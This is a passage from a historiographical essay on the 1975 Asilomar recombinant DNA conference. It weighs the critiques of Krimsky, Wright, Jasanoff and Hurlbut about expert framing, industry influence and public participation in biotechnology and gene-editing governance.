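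The people who framed the question also settled it, from the Berg letter through the conference statement to the interim rules. The NIH, which issued the permanent guidelines, also paid for much of the research they covered. By the time Fredrickson consulted outside advisers in February 1976, they were commenting on a draft made up of containment levels. An adviser could argue for P4 instead of P3, but it was much harder to argue that the process had started from the wrong question.

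Weiner later made the same complaint when he called the result "a technical fix", meaning that scientists had defined a technical problem and solved it by technical means. Krimsky asked whether citizens should "defer decisions on the risks and benefits of new technologies to scientific experts". He thought Cambridge had shown an alternative, and the city's procedure mattered more to him than its decision.

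The decision slightly weakens Krimsky's argument, though. The Cambridge board, made up of citizens rather than molecular biologists, spent five months questioning experts on both sides and then recommended roughly the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. This suggests that the narrow framing probably hadn't distorted the safety rules very much. Its main effect was to exclude subjects other than safety. The Cambridge board didn't really restore them either, because the city had set it up to assess local risks.

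### Wright: power, industry and the retreat from controls

Wright's *Molecular Politics* covers the United States and Britain from 1972 to 1982 in nearly 600 pages. She worked on the subject for almost two decades and used interviews and dozens of archival collections in addition to Weiner's. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) is an essay from the 1990s that went online only in 2016. In it, she suggests that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology to come out of a laboratory, because it arrived in the heyday of the copying machine and of American laws that opened government meetings and records. Her sources for the essay range from committee transcripts to a microbiologist's telephone log.

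Wright set out to explain how quickly the controls on recombinant DNA research came and went. She rejects Berg and Singer's explanation that the rules followed the evidence. She argues that much uncertainty persisted throughout the decade, so no particular policy followed from the science. In her view, social interests settled the issue, rather than answers to technical questions. Scientists wanted to protect their autonomy, governments were afraid of falling behind other countries in a promising industry, and companies wanted to develop products.

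To explain how these interests became policy, Wright draws on a dispute in political science. Robert Dahl, in *Who Governs?* (1961), measured power by who won open disagreements over policy. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that powerful groups also win by keeping some questions from coming up for decision. A historian who followed Dahl would study the votes at Asilomar and find a few dissenters losing to a large majority. One who followed Bachrach and Baratz would also study the subjects that never reached a vote, such as the wider ethics of genetic engineering, which the organizers had left off the agenda.

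Wright also drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought that accepted ways of talking about a subject have power because they determine what counts as a sensible thing to say. On this view, the conference's longest-lasting product was its vocabulary of hosts, vectors and containment levels. Wright argued that the definition of recombinant DNA as a purely technical problem started at Asilomar and became, in her word, a "dogma" among molecular biologists. Later committees adopted this definition, along with the assumption that biomedical researchers belonged at the center of any decision.

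The economic part of her argument mostly concerns the years after 1976, the year that Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded. In 1977 researchers reported that they had got *E. coli* to make the hormone somatostatin from a synthetic gene, which showed that a bacterium might manufacture a drug. Wright's sources document frequent contact between companies and government in this period:

- On June 2, 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines, the NIH director met representatives of private industry.
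- Around December 1977, officials met at the Commerce Department to discuss how companies might comply with the guidelines voluntarily.
- In October 1978 and again in May 1979, officials of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the NIH, met the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association.
- In March 1981 the Confederation of British Industry wrote a paper on growing recombinant organisms in large volumes, and a copy went into the NIH's files.

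The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, so the timing is consistent with company influence. The meetings show that companies had access and cared about the outcome, but not that officials changed a rule because a company asked. The guidelines that followed the first meeting on the list were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, which is a reason for caution. But they did not bind privately funded companies, and perhaps that was all the companies needed at that point.

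Wright's account doesn't depend on bribes or secret instructions, however. As biologists founded or advised companies, their scientific interests became harder to distinguish from commercial ones. Governments that saw biotechnology as a future industry had reason to fear that strict rules would push it abroad. The British government published a white paper on biotechnology in March 1981. The narrow framing also made the controls easy to remove. If infection was the only accepted reason for regulating the research, regulators had no reason left once experts agreed that infection was unlikely. The rules gave no basis for objecting to commercial control of living things or to changes to human genes.

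Commercial competition also put pressure on the rules while they were in force. Yi cites the race to clone the insulin gene, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the regulations that grew out of Asilomar. He also traces commercial interest to an earlier date than Wright's main evidence, since Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium.

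Weiner strengthened this part of the case at a conference in Kent, England, in April 1979. He criticized biologists who said that they had been acting politically when they raised the alarm five years earlier but were acting scientifically now that they played it down. He warned that the public would see such statements as self-serving, and he thought it naive to separate science from politics so neatly. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, had told him in an interview that the 1973 Gordon Conference letter was, in retrospect, "more of a political statement than anything". If politics influenced the biologists when they raised the alarm, it is reasonable to ask whether it also influenced them when they played it down.

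### What the comparison with Britain can prove

Wright's comparison of Britain with the United States was close to a controlled one. Biologists in both countries could read the same journals, and some had been at Asilomar together. If the evidence had determined policy, the two countries should have had much the same rules throughout.

British and American policy differed from 1976 to 1978. Britain had set up a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, the people most likely to catch an infection first. The American committees had no equivalent. Wright attributes the difference to the greater strength of the British labor movement and its concern with industrial hazards. After 1978 the union representatives still had reservations, but pressure for deregulation and fear of foreign competition overcame them, and British policy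 again resembled American policy.

*The Politics of Uncertainty* (1986), by David Bennett, Peter Glasner and David Travis, had already told much of the British half of the story. Kingsbury, in *Manipulating Genetic Research*, calls the book detailed and factual. Wright's main advance was to compare the two countries over a longer period.

The comparison works well for the first two years. The same evidence led to different rules, and the most visible difference was who sat on the committee. This is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists simply derived the right level of caution from the data.

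The comparison with Britain works less well after 1978, the period that matters most to the argument. Industrial pressure was growing in both countries, but so was the body of reassuring research. Davis says that favorable results from several risk experiments did much to support the later relaxation. Officials and scientists on both sides of the Atlantic were also hearing the same evidence, since the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization held a joint workshop on the hazards of cloning viral DNA in January 1978. Industrial pressure and reassuring research would therefore both lead us to expect the two countries to converge. A better test would be a country that had the evidence but no biotechnology industry to promote, or one where the industry grew up before the evidence arrived. Wright had addressed the evidence in a 1986 study, arguing that politics shaped the scientific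 consensus on hazards as well, but the comparison with Britain can't establish that further claim.

### Framing or economic interest

Krimsky and Wright overlap a great deal, but their explanations differ. Krimsky argues that the decisive step came early, when scientists defined the question. They could have done this with entirely good motives, and much of his evidence suggests that they did. Wright agrees that framing mattered but treats it as one way powerful groups get what they want. On her account, even a broader discussion in 1975 would later have faced companies and governments with a great deal to gain.

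Framing better explains the years up to 1976, when there was little industry to please and the scientists wrote rules that dismayed many of their colleagues. A profession acting only in its economic interest would probably not have called the moratorium. Economic interest better explains why the controls weakened so fast from 1978 onward. By then the technical framing had been in place for several years and had supported strict rules as easily as loose ones, so it doesn't explain the change by itself.

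The two accounts also suggest different remedies, and the British case is difficult for Krimsky's. If the problem was that only experts took part, the remedy is to include other people. Britain included the unions, and they made a difference for about two years. A defender of Krimsky could reply that the union members had joined a committee whose subject was already laboratory hazard, so they could argue for tighter containment but couldn't get the committee to consider a different question. That seems right, but it also means that giving outsiders seats on a committee is not enough.

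Krimsky moved some way toward Wright's position. In 1985 he wrote about the "corporate capture" of genetic technologies for *Decoding Biotechnology*, a special issue of Science for the People's magazine, and surveyed scientists' ties to companies.

Herbert Gottweis, an Austrian political scientist, shifted the emphasis back toward language in *Governing Molecules: The Discursive Politics of Genetic Engineering in Europe and the United States* (1998), which also used Weiner's collection. His approach qualifies Wright's because it does not take interests as given. A government acquires an interest in biotechnology only after somebody persuades its officials that gene splicing is an industry of the future and that the nation is in a race, and in the early 1970s few people outside the laboratories thought of it that way. Wright's combination of theories is open to the same objection. She uses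 interests to explain why people talked as they did, then uses Foucault to argue that ways of talking have power of their own, but she does not make it entirely clear which comes first.

The idea that industry wants weaker controls also needs some qualification. National controls weakened as commerce grew, but Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that local regulation helped the industry operate in Greater Boston, now home to the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

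### How reviewers answered

Davis reviewed *Genetic Alchemy* for *Nature* in 1983. He was not neutral. He had written to Berg about the controversy as early as September 1974, and in *Altering the Public Image of Science*, Crow describes the theme of Davis's collected essays as the belief that science can be objective and suffers when people politicize it. Davis granted that the book's chronology was scholarly and that it had enough references to be a useful source. He also credited Krimsky with the insight that young molecular biologists had grown up distrusting authority and felt virtuous about showing that scientists could be open. But he thought Krimsky's "populist social perspectives" dominated the book. He complained that Krimsky never considered that public participation might have slowed things down, or that the public might have "a right to be spared from scaremongering".

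He also reversed the criticism of Asilomar, arguing that the conference had been much too open. He thought a hundred and fifty people under worldwide publicity could not evaluate a technical question, and he would have preferred a small committee. Some participants said the event resembled a religious revival. In his view, the finely graded scale of hazards it produced rested on guesswork. He called it "a certification of undemonstrated risks" and said a handful of dissident scientists then used it to frighten the public.

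Krimsky and Davis both thought that molecular biologists had taken charge of a problem outside their expertise. Davis wanted them to listen to investigators of infectious disease, some of whom doubted that a little foreign DNA would make *E. coli* more dangerous than bacteria already well adapted to survive in nature. Krimsky wanted citizens involved. Davis proposed that experts should first evaluate the risks and that the public, through its representatives, should then decide which were acceptable. For Krimsky, the most important step comes before that evaluation, when somebody chooses which risks the experts will look at and whether risk is the only subject. Davis's proposal skips this step, and at Asilomar the experts made that choice too.

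Davis is more convincing when he accuses Krimsky of treating the two sides unequally. Krimsky accepted that the feared dangers had not materialized. Yet according to Davis, he dismissed the scientific case for each loosening of the guidelines and treated even far-fetched objections with great respect. This is a fair complaint about Krimsky's treatment of 1979 or 1980, when there were several years of experiments to go on, though it would be unfair about 1975, given Fredrickson's rule against judging the conference by hindsight. A historian who wants to show that officials relaxed the rules for bad reasons has to deal with the possibility that they also had good ones. The same objection applies to Wright, because scientists can have an interest in believing something that is also true.

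Other reviewers accused Krimsky of bias because he had served on the Cambridge board. This objection to his argument is fairly weak, since the same test would disqualify Fredrickson, Watson and Davis himself, but it is a reason to read him carefully on Cambridge. Krimsky also had admirers, one of whom called him an excellent social historian and singled out his use of formal logic to take apart the participants' speeches, letters and testimony.

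*Molecular Politics* was better received by historians and social scientists, who admired its extensive research and its attempt to connect small committee decisions with the larger economy. Their doubts were mostly about whether its theories fit together.

By then scientists had produced a rival history, Watson and Tooze's *The DNA Story*. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a study of the European side of the controversy, notes that the editors promised to be as impartial as possible but that the book clearly reflected their own opinions. They called the story a drama in two acts, which opened with calls for a moratorium and ended almost eight years later in "a worldwide boom industry based on DNA". Wright's account has the same beginning and nearly the same ending, but Wright thought the industry helped to explain why the controls disappeared, while Watson and Tooze saw it as the happy outcome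 of a foolish panic.

Leber, a historian who had no part in the original fight, makes the most recent criticism. Leber accepts that Weiner's collection exposed a myth about neutral science, but argues that it helped create another. In the work of Weiner, Krimsky, Wright and others, Asilomar came to stand for secrecy and self-interest, and Cambridge for openness and democracy, although neither place fit its role very well. Weiner contributed to this by filming the Cambridge hearings and questioning people about them at length, which left historians a great deal of material on Cambridge.

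The critics Krimsky, Wright and Gottweis all drew a large part of their sources from one collection, built by a man who already believed that science and politics were inseparable. Their similar conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the three had worked from independent sources. The collection also contains plenty of testimony from the other side, including interviews with Berg, Tooze and Ptashne, and a reader who distrusts the critics can check it at MIT.

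## Jasanoff and Hurlbut: scientists should not decide what needs governing

Krimsky and Wright mainly studied what scientists and officials did in the 1970s. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University are more interested in how people have used the story since. They would object to treating Asilomar as a model even if everyone there had behaved perfectly. They think a democracy should decide for itself which questions a new technology raises, and that people who follow the Asilomar model leave that choice to the scientists who developed the technology.

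### From national differences to gene editing

Jasanoff doubted that scientists simply discover the right questions, partly because she had compared how different countries handled the same science. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) follows biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. American regulators mostly asked whether a particular product was safe. British regulators paid more attention to the process of genetic engineering, and Germans also argued about the state's role in promoting the technology. Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a country's citizens expect experts and officials to establish and defend the facts behind public decisions. If three democracies could see different problems in one technology, people in 1975 might reasonably have seen problems in recombinant DNA other than laboratory containment.

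In 2015 Jasanoff and Hurlbut turned to CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR made it realistic to edit human embryos, and the resulting children could pass the changes on to their descendants. A group that included Berg and Baltimore had called for a worldwide moratorium on such heritable editing, and the US national academies were planning an international summit with Asilomar as a precedent. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha first replied in the *Guardian* with *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (2015), which argued that an expert moratorium was no substitute for public debate. They made the full case that fall in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

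They object in particular to Berg's remark in 2008 that Asilomar allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". They find in it the assumptions that geneticists have a right to push research to its limits and that only a technically defined hazard can justify restraint. Their counterexample is a 2011 report by Germany's national Ethics Council on testing embryos for genetic disease before implantation. Eleven members wanted to forbid the procedure. The majority of thirteen would allow it only under strict conditions, as the German parliament later did. Nobody in that debate had to show that the test was physically dangerous, whereas the Asilomar participants advised against some experiments only because the organisms might hurt someone.

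### The story in four steps

Jasanoff and her colleagues call the remembered version of the conference "Asilomar-in-memory". As they describe it, the story runs roughly like this:

1. Technology moves quickly, and the law lags behind it.
2. Scientists at the frontier therefore see a danger first, and it falls to them to raise the alarm.
3. The public learns what is at stake when the scientists announce it, and can only react.
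4. By then the scientists have defined the problem, so nobody asks what the technology is for or who will own it.

Hurlbut's 2015 chapter on the legacy of Asilomar, *Remembering the Future*, appeared in a book about "sociotechnical imaginaries". These are pictures of a good future, reached through science and technology, that enough people share for governments and other institutions to act on them. In the Asilomar picture, scientists push ahead with research and also watch for its dangers on everyone's behalf. This picture can affect policy even if it is inaccurate, because the officials who plan the next such meeting may know little else about what happened in 1975.

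The claim that law generally lags behind science is doubtful. Lawyers at Asilomar reminded the participants that negligence law already applied to their work. According to *CRISPR Democracy*, when American officials later approved the release of genetically modified crops, activists had to sue to make the officials follow existing requirements, such as preparing an environmental impact statement.

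The law on heritable editing is older than CRISPR, and the technology is now catching up with it. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a European treaty on biomedicine, forbids interventions meant to change the genomes of a person's descendants. *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory* (Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2018) counted 29 countries that had signed and ratified it. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that in the United States, the start-up Origin Genomics thinks it may be time to reconsider the prohibition. The company aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, which again makes the question one that experts can answer.

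The claim is partly true, though. No American statute specifically covered gene splicing in 1974, and the NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies. Jasanoff herself said in 2025 that biotechnology's tools are "advancing faster than the conversations we need to have about their implications" (Spiked Media, *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*, 2025). She accepts that there is a lag but doesn't think it entitles scientists to fill the gap on their own.

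The belief that law lags behind science may also help to make it lag. In slides for a policy summit, Hurlbut (2019) quoted Baltimore's case against fixed rules for such a fast-moving science, which makes the slowness of law a reason not to legislate. Hurlbut also quoted his interview with He Jiankui, the Chinese researcher who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He Jiankui said a famous scientist had told him, "Don't worry about the ethics, in five years, ten years, everything will change." This is hearsay from a man with an obvious reason to share the blame, but it is also what we would expect from someone who had learned that rules always follow the research.

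The critics call scientists' appeals for responsible research "wholly laudable" and don't dispute that scientists often see a danger first. Someone without Pollack's training would probably not have noticed what was wrong with putting SV40 into a gut bacterium. But the critics think noticing one danger gives a person no special authority to say which other questions matter.

The idea of a public that can only react matches how Asilomar is remembered better than what happened. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the conference as a performance in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses. Taylor and Dewsbury, quoted in Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), say the public role celebrated in the story is "one of dependence". Yet Cambridge held its own inquiry in the 1970s, and Congress considered legislation. Berg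 and Singer count the absence of restrictive national legislation as a success, while the critics object to more or less the same outcome.

Ownership is the critics' best example of a question the conference left out. Berg and Singer's defense that the wider applications were still speculative is reasonable for the redesign of human beings, but not for patents. Stanford had filed its patent application before the conference, and Cohen, one of the inventors, attended. Jasanoff and colleagues report that participants did not discuss intellectual property. They add that some Americans still could not afford insulin thirty-five years after Genentech first made it with recombinant DNA. However, a debate among biologists in 1975 would probably have had little effect on drug prices.

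They overstate one of the omissions. They write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not come up, but the conference statement's ten-liter limit shows that the participants considered scale, though only as a matter of safety.

### Does self-regulation breed distrust?

Hurlbut (2025) made a bolder claim in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* shortly before the fiftieth anniversary. He argued that Asilomar's legacy lay in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its specific rules. He wrote that this approach "may elicit public acquiescence and secure scientific autonomy in the short run", but in the end has "engendered reactive distrust".

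The claim about autonomy is easy to support, since Congress passed none of its recombinant DNA bills and the research went ahead. There is mixed evidence for the causal claim about distrust, which covers fifty years.

In the United States, the objections came early and mostly faded, which is nearly the reverse of acquiescence followed by distrust. *CRISPR Democracy* quotes Senator Kennedy's complaint that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." It also describes skepticism among the public and policymakers soon after the conference, which scientists tried to appease by adding a few public representatives to the RAC.

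The main evidence for a delayed reaction is the fight over genetically modified crops. The Asilomar participants did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to reliably assess the risks. When companies began selling such crops in the 1990s, opponents destroyed research plots and organized boycotts, some countries restricted American imports, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha interpret this as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

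The crop fight shows that the 1975 safety rules had not settled those questions, but it is much weaker evidence that self-regulation caused the distrust. Union representatives had helped oversee the research in Britain, so if exclusion in the 1970s were the main cause, Britain should have had less trouble with modified crops than the United States. It had a good deal more. The mad cow scandal had just given the British public a separate reason to distrust official assurances about food. Hurlbut could reply that Europeans were rejecting an American settlement they had no say in. That may be right, but then trade and corporate power are as much to blame as self-regulation.

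Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science and technology policy program at the University of Michigan, extends the argument to poorer countries. She presented Asilomar as a lost chance in *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015), and Blue and Hogan cite her for the view that such meetings miss an opportunity to address social concerns democratically and in advance. In a 2025 editorial for *Science*, which the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarizes, she argues that the conference reinforced the idea that only people with scientific expertise should guide regulation and that physical risk should be the main concern. Governments and civil society groups in the Global South later took a different view. Some consulted farmers or contested the patents on modified crops, and some countries imposed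 moratoria or bans. Western scientists dismissed these responses, and Parthasarathy thinks that taking them seriously would probably have increased trust in rich countries as well as poor ones.

Her examples are good evidence that people outside the meeting would have raised different questions. *CRISPR Democracy* says nobody at Asilomar came from the developing world. The claim about trust is harder to assess because it depends on how a conference that never took place would have turned out. A broader meeting might have reassured people, or it might have started the fight over crops twenty years earlier.

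The critics also point out that American biologists kept having to add oversight after 1975. When Watson ran the Human Genome Project, he set aside money for ethics research, partly so that nobody could accuse him of being a closet eugenicist. In the 2000s, institutions created committees to supervise work with embryonic stem cells. Leading scientists evidently did not expect the public simply to trust them to behave well. But the debates over eugenics and embryos would have been bitter whatever had happened at Asilomar.

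Surveys don't show a general collapse of trust in science, either. Seyd, in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, reviews national and international polls and finds little evidence of a crisis, although trust has become polarized in some countries. Larson and Bersoff (2025), in *Science's big problem is a loss of influence*, conclude that people still trust scientists highly. Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, reports a decline in the United States but dates it from early 2025, which makes Asilomar an unlikely cause. Someone can trust scientists in general and still distrust companies that sell modified seeds, so the polls don't refute Hurlbut. But without their support, his case rests mostly on particular controversies, which support the more modest claim that leaving a question off the agenda does not stop people from fighting about it later.

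### The case for starting with experts

The best reply to Jasanoff and Hurlbut is that somebody had to decide what to do about the experiments that worried Berg, which in 1974 were only months away. Scientists and the NIH produced detailed national rules 23 months after the Berg letter. A worldwide discussion of what genetic engineering was for would have taken much longer and might never have reached a decision. In the meantime, either the moratorium would have continued with no legal force, or the experiments would have restarted without rules.

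Alexander Capron, one of the few nonscientists at Asilomar, made a similar point in a *New York Times* article, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). He argued that the conference succeeded only because the organizers had narrowed the questions to safety, which made agreement possible. The Cambridge inquiry, which also kept to a narrow question, supports his argument.

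Some writers on gene editing would still begin with the people who do the work. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that either an international moratorium or ordinary law would achieve its aims. They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus" developed jointly by researchers, clinicians and others in the field. Scientists can also raise objections that go beyond safety. In a November 2025 statement, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) opposed heritable editing because of unresolved safety problems and its implications for human dignity and social justice, and compared editing for enhancement to eugenics.

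Jasanoff and Hurlbut have a partial answer. They want wider participation in setting the agenda and the ability to change it later, but they don't propose that a citizens' panel estimate the chance that a bacterium will escape. *CRISPR Democracy* recommends the "analytic-deliberative" model from a 1996 National Research Council report. In the usual procedure, experts measure a risk and officials then decide whether it is acceptable. In the analytic-deliberative model, people first discuss what the experts should study, the experts study it, and people then discuss the results and may change the original question. The NIH guidelines could also be revised, but nothing in the procedure prompted officials to ask whether containment was still the right subject.

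This answers the objection about expertise better than the one about time. Saha and colleagues say that society should reject the idea of a race that leaves no time for deliberation, and that consensus might mean a temporary agreement to slow or stop some research. But somebody would have to declare and enforce that pause, and in 1974 only the scientists could do so quickly. A more workable arrangement might be for experts to stop the urgent experiments while other people decide what the longer discussion should cover. Gregorowius, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp (2017) argue similarly in *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* that self-regulation together with public deliberation can lead to regulation.

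Many scientists have come to partly agree with the critics. Blue and Hogan report that participants at a twenty-fifth anniversary meeting organized by Capron, including many of the 1975 organizers, agreed that the original model no longer suited a field with such strong commercial interests and polarized opinions. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not be the only people with a say in how science moves forward.

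### The Global Observatory for Genome Editing

Jasanoff and Hurlbut (2018), in *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing*, proposed a permanent institution as an alternative to expert summits. Saha and colleagues, including the geneticist George Church and the stem cell biologist George Daley, worked out what it would do. It would collect ethical and policy responses to gene editing from around the world, analyze where they agreed and conflicted, and hold regular discussions on neglected questions with people whom expert bodies tend to overlook. It would not give policy advice or try to reach a consensus. They considered most public consultations inadequate because they are held only once, for a narrow purpose that the participants did not choose.

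After He Jiankui's announcement, national science academies set up a commission on heritable editing. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha objected to letting such a body set the agenda for the world. They founded the Observatory in 2020, and it held an online international meeting that year.

Its largest event so far was a summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on May 21–23, 2025. Anyone could register free or watch online. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*, scientific presentations were in the minority, and specialists in disability, religion and law spoke alongside artists and activists. The center is an advocacy group and one of its staff spoke at the summit, but its contrast with the three earlier summits, which science academies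 organized, seems fair. *The CRISPR Journal* published 18 essays to accompany the event. In *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing*, Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues (2025) note that some contributors firmly opposed heritable editing while others cared most about wider access to gene editing.

The organizing committee ended the summit by calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. Its *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* proposed four principles for drafting the charter: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider who benefits from innovation and who bears its risks, expand the range of questions, and reimagine the limits of research.

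The format resembled Asilomar's more than the critics might wish. *CRISPR Democracy* had urged the academies to come down from the "summit", but ten years later its authors held their own, with chosen speakers and a closing statement of principles from the organizers. It differed from Asilomar in who spoke and what they discussed. In *Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure*, Schutz (2025), a largely sympathetic critic, sees an unresolved tension between the urgency of science and the pace of ethical deliberation, and thinks global inequalities still shape the debate.

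The Observatory has therefore done part of what its founders promised, by bringing together people who rarely meet and publishing their disagreements. It has not produced the charter's text or changed any country's rules, though it never claimed the power to make rules. *Navigating the human gene editing scene*, a review of policy for Africa, describes international governance of heritable editing as still fragmented and largely voluntary. Origin Genomics can test its technology in New York without first answering any of the Observatory's questions.

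## Was the meeting narrowed to protect research freedom?

Jasanoff and Hurlbut's objection to Asilomar does not depend on the organizers' motives, but an older criticism does. Krimsky and Wright argued that molecular biologists defined the problem in a way that kept them in control of it, and activists still repeat a blunter version. Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, say that the conference "enshrined the precedent that scientists would oversee their own enterprises".

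The charge combines three claims: that the agenda was narrow, that the organizers meant it to be, and that they were trying to avoid outside control. The organizers have said openly that they kept the agenda narrow on purpose. Their motive is harder to establish. The best evidence of it is whom they invited, what they ruled out, how they got the participants to agree, and what some of them knew about a patent.

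### Berg's invitation list

The organizing committee met at MIT on September 10, 1974, to plan the conference. Berg asked colleagues to suggest participants, but Fredrickson says the final list was Berg's. The Berg letter had called for a meeting of "involved scientists", and that is largely what he assembled. Nobody came as the delegate of an organization.

Fredrickson's list of participants names 144 people besides the journalists. Nearly all were research scientists. About ten were administrators or safety officers from the NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Academy. Four worked in industry, at Merck, General Electric, G.D. Searle and the Italian firm Lepetit. Apart from the press, the only participants clearly from outside science were four lawyers. One of them, Maxine Singer's husband Daniel, put together the panel of lawyers who spoke on Wednesday evening.

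Berg later remembered a slightly more varied group. In an interview for the case study *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), he said that ethicists had spoken and that the insulin maker Eli Lilly had been represented. The list includes no one from Eli Lilly and no professional ethicist, although two of the lawyers, Daniel Singer and Harold Green, held posts at the Hastings Institute, a bioethics center.

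Krimsky complained that few participants came from the health sciences and none represented environmental interests. He thought the organizers could have asked medical associations for nominations, put out an open call for papers, and approached environmental and occupational health groups. He admitted that this would have risked "losing control of the issues", which he believed was the organizers' main worry.

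He is right about environmental groups and labor unions. Kourilsky, who was there, also thought the meeting lacked ecologists with a global point of view. The complaint about health is weaker, because Ephraim Anderson and Stanley Falkow both had medical backgrounds, the NIH sent its head of environmental health and safety, and researchers came from a veterinary college and a poultry research station. But Anderson thought far too few participants had handled dangerous germs.

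Three cases suggest how the organizers selected outsiders. Berg invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of Science for the People who had warned the public about gene manipulation in 1969, but Beckwith did not attend. Donald Brown, who chaired the working group on animal DNA, asked Ethan Signer of MIT about the risks of hybrid organisms, but Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and the control of research instead. Yi reports that the organizers considered inviting Signer but did not. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, wrote to Berg on his own initiative asking to speak and was allowed to.

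The organizers seem to have selected people by subject. They invited Beckwith, which they would hardly have done if they simply wanted to keep radicals out, and they didn't ignore Dworkin, as they could have if they wanted no legal advice. Dworkin wanted to discuss what would happen if an experiment hurt someone, which fitted a meeting on biohazards. Signer's subject, the consequences of successful experiments, fitted less well.

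### The reporters

Reporters could attend the whole meeting but could not file stories until it ended, which suggests that the organizers were worried about looking secretive. Berg told Grace that reporters could ask questions and join the evening conversations, and that he had wanted to avoid "a secretive meeting of scientists". President Nixon had resigned over Watergate the previous August, and Brenner later recalled how much the Americans feared being accused of a cover-up. Participants voted on whether reporters should have to switch off their own recorders if the official one was switched off, and Brenner remembered being the only person in favor.

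The embargo protected the discussion from outside reaction for four days but gave the organizers no control over the coverage. Fredrickson found the coverage generally laudatory, but two years later Time wrote of scare headlines. The day after the conference, the Boston Globe's front page invoked the "Andromeda Strain", the deadly microbe in Michael Crichton's novel.

Michael Rogers of Rolling Stone wrote the most vivid account of the meeting, *The Pandora's Box Congress* (Rogers, 1975), published that June. He expanded it into a book, *Biohazard*, in 1977. The Harvard Crimson's review, *Gene Envy* (1977), credits him with struggling through genetics textbooks while other journalists read wire-service releases. The article came out a year before the NIH guidelines, so he could not shape it to fit the outcome. Fredrickson took several scenes from Rogers, including Anderson's challenge to the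 plasmid group and Singer's question to Watson about what had changed.

### The subjects Baltimore excluded

In his opening remarks, Baltimore asked the participants not to discuss the use of recombinant DNA to alter human beings or its use in weapons. According to Yi, he thought that the values and politics involved in altering people could obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. Krimsky says the organizers also set aside commercial uses, but Yi does not list these among Baltimore's exclusions, and it may be that nobody raised them.

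Berg and Singer later defended the narrow agenda by arguing that the wider applications were speculative and time was short. That is a reasonable defense for leaving out the alteration of human beings, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons. The participants spent a good deal of time on the possibility that *E. coli* might acquire a toxin gene by accident, and someone who could transfer such a gene by accident could presumably do it on purpose. Baltimore told Grace that the conference had succeeded because it kept to scientific questions on which the participants had some expertise. He said it had avoided even biological weapons, where there was a strong moral case to make. His reason has some merit, since air locks and weakened bacteria would not stop someone who intends to release a germ. Dealing with weapons would have required other experts and probably other governments.

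The organizers had no doubts about the decision afterward. Berg included leaving out ethics among the choices that were "smart in retrospect".

The organizers had already narrowed the Berg letter for a similar reason. Baltimore told an interviewer that the signers asked for a halt only to Type 1 and Type 2 experiments partly because colleagues would accept those requests without much thought. The arguments against joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids were more convoluted, and a strong stand on them would have made the letter harder for colleagues to accept. This supports the organizers' claim that they narrowed the meeting to get agreement, because they had done the same with a safety question that involved no ethics or politics. It is also a little uncomfortable for them, because it means that what their colleagues would accept had some influence on what they warned about.

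### The open letter from Science for the People

On Wednesday morning, the participants received *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, which Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote on behalf of the genetic engineering group of Science for the People. Fredrickson quotes their main demand, that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". They also wanted the moratorium extended until several proposals for arranging this participation had taken effect.

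The nine people who signed the letter, including Signer, were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists from Harvard, MIT and Boston University. Nobody at Asilomar could dismiss it as the work of people who did not understand the science, and a meeting of molecular biologists was arguably well suited to discuss a disagreement among colleagues about who should govern their field.

The participants never formally discussed the letter. Scientific talks filled the rest of the morning, and they had only a day left to produce a statement. Accepting the letter's proposal would also have meant going home without the decision they had come to make. These are understandable reasons for not adopting the letter, but they don't explain why nobody set aside half an hour to discuss it.

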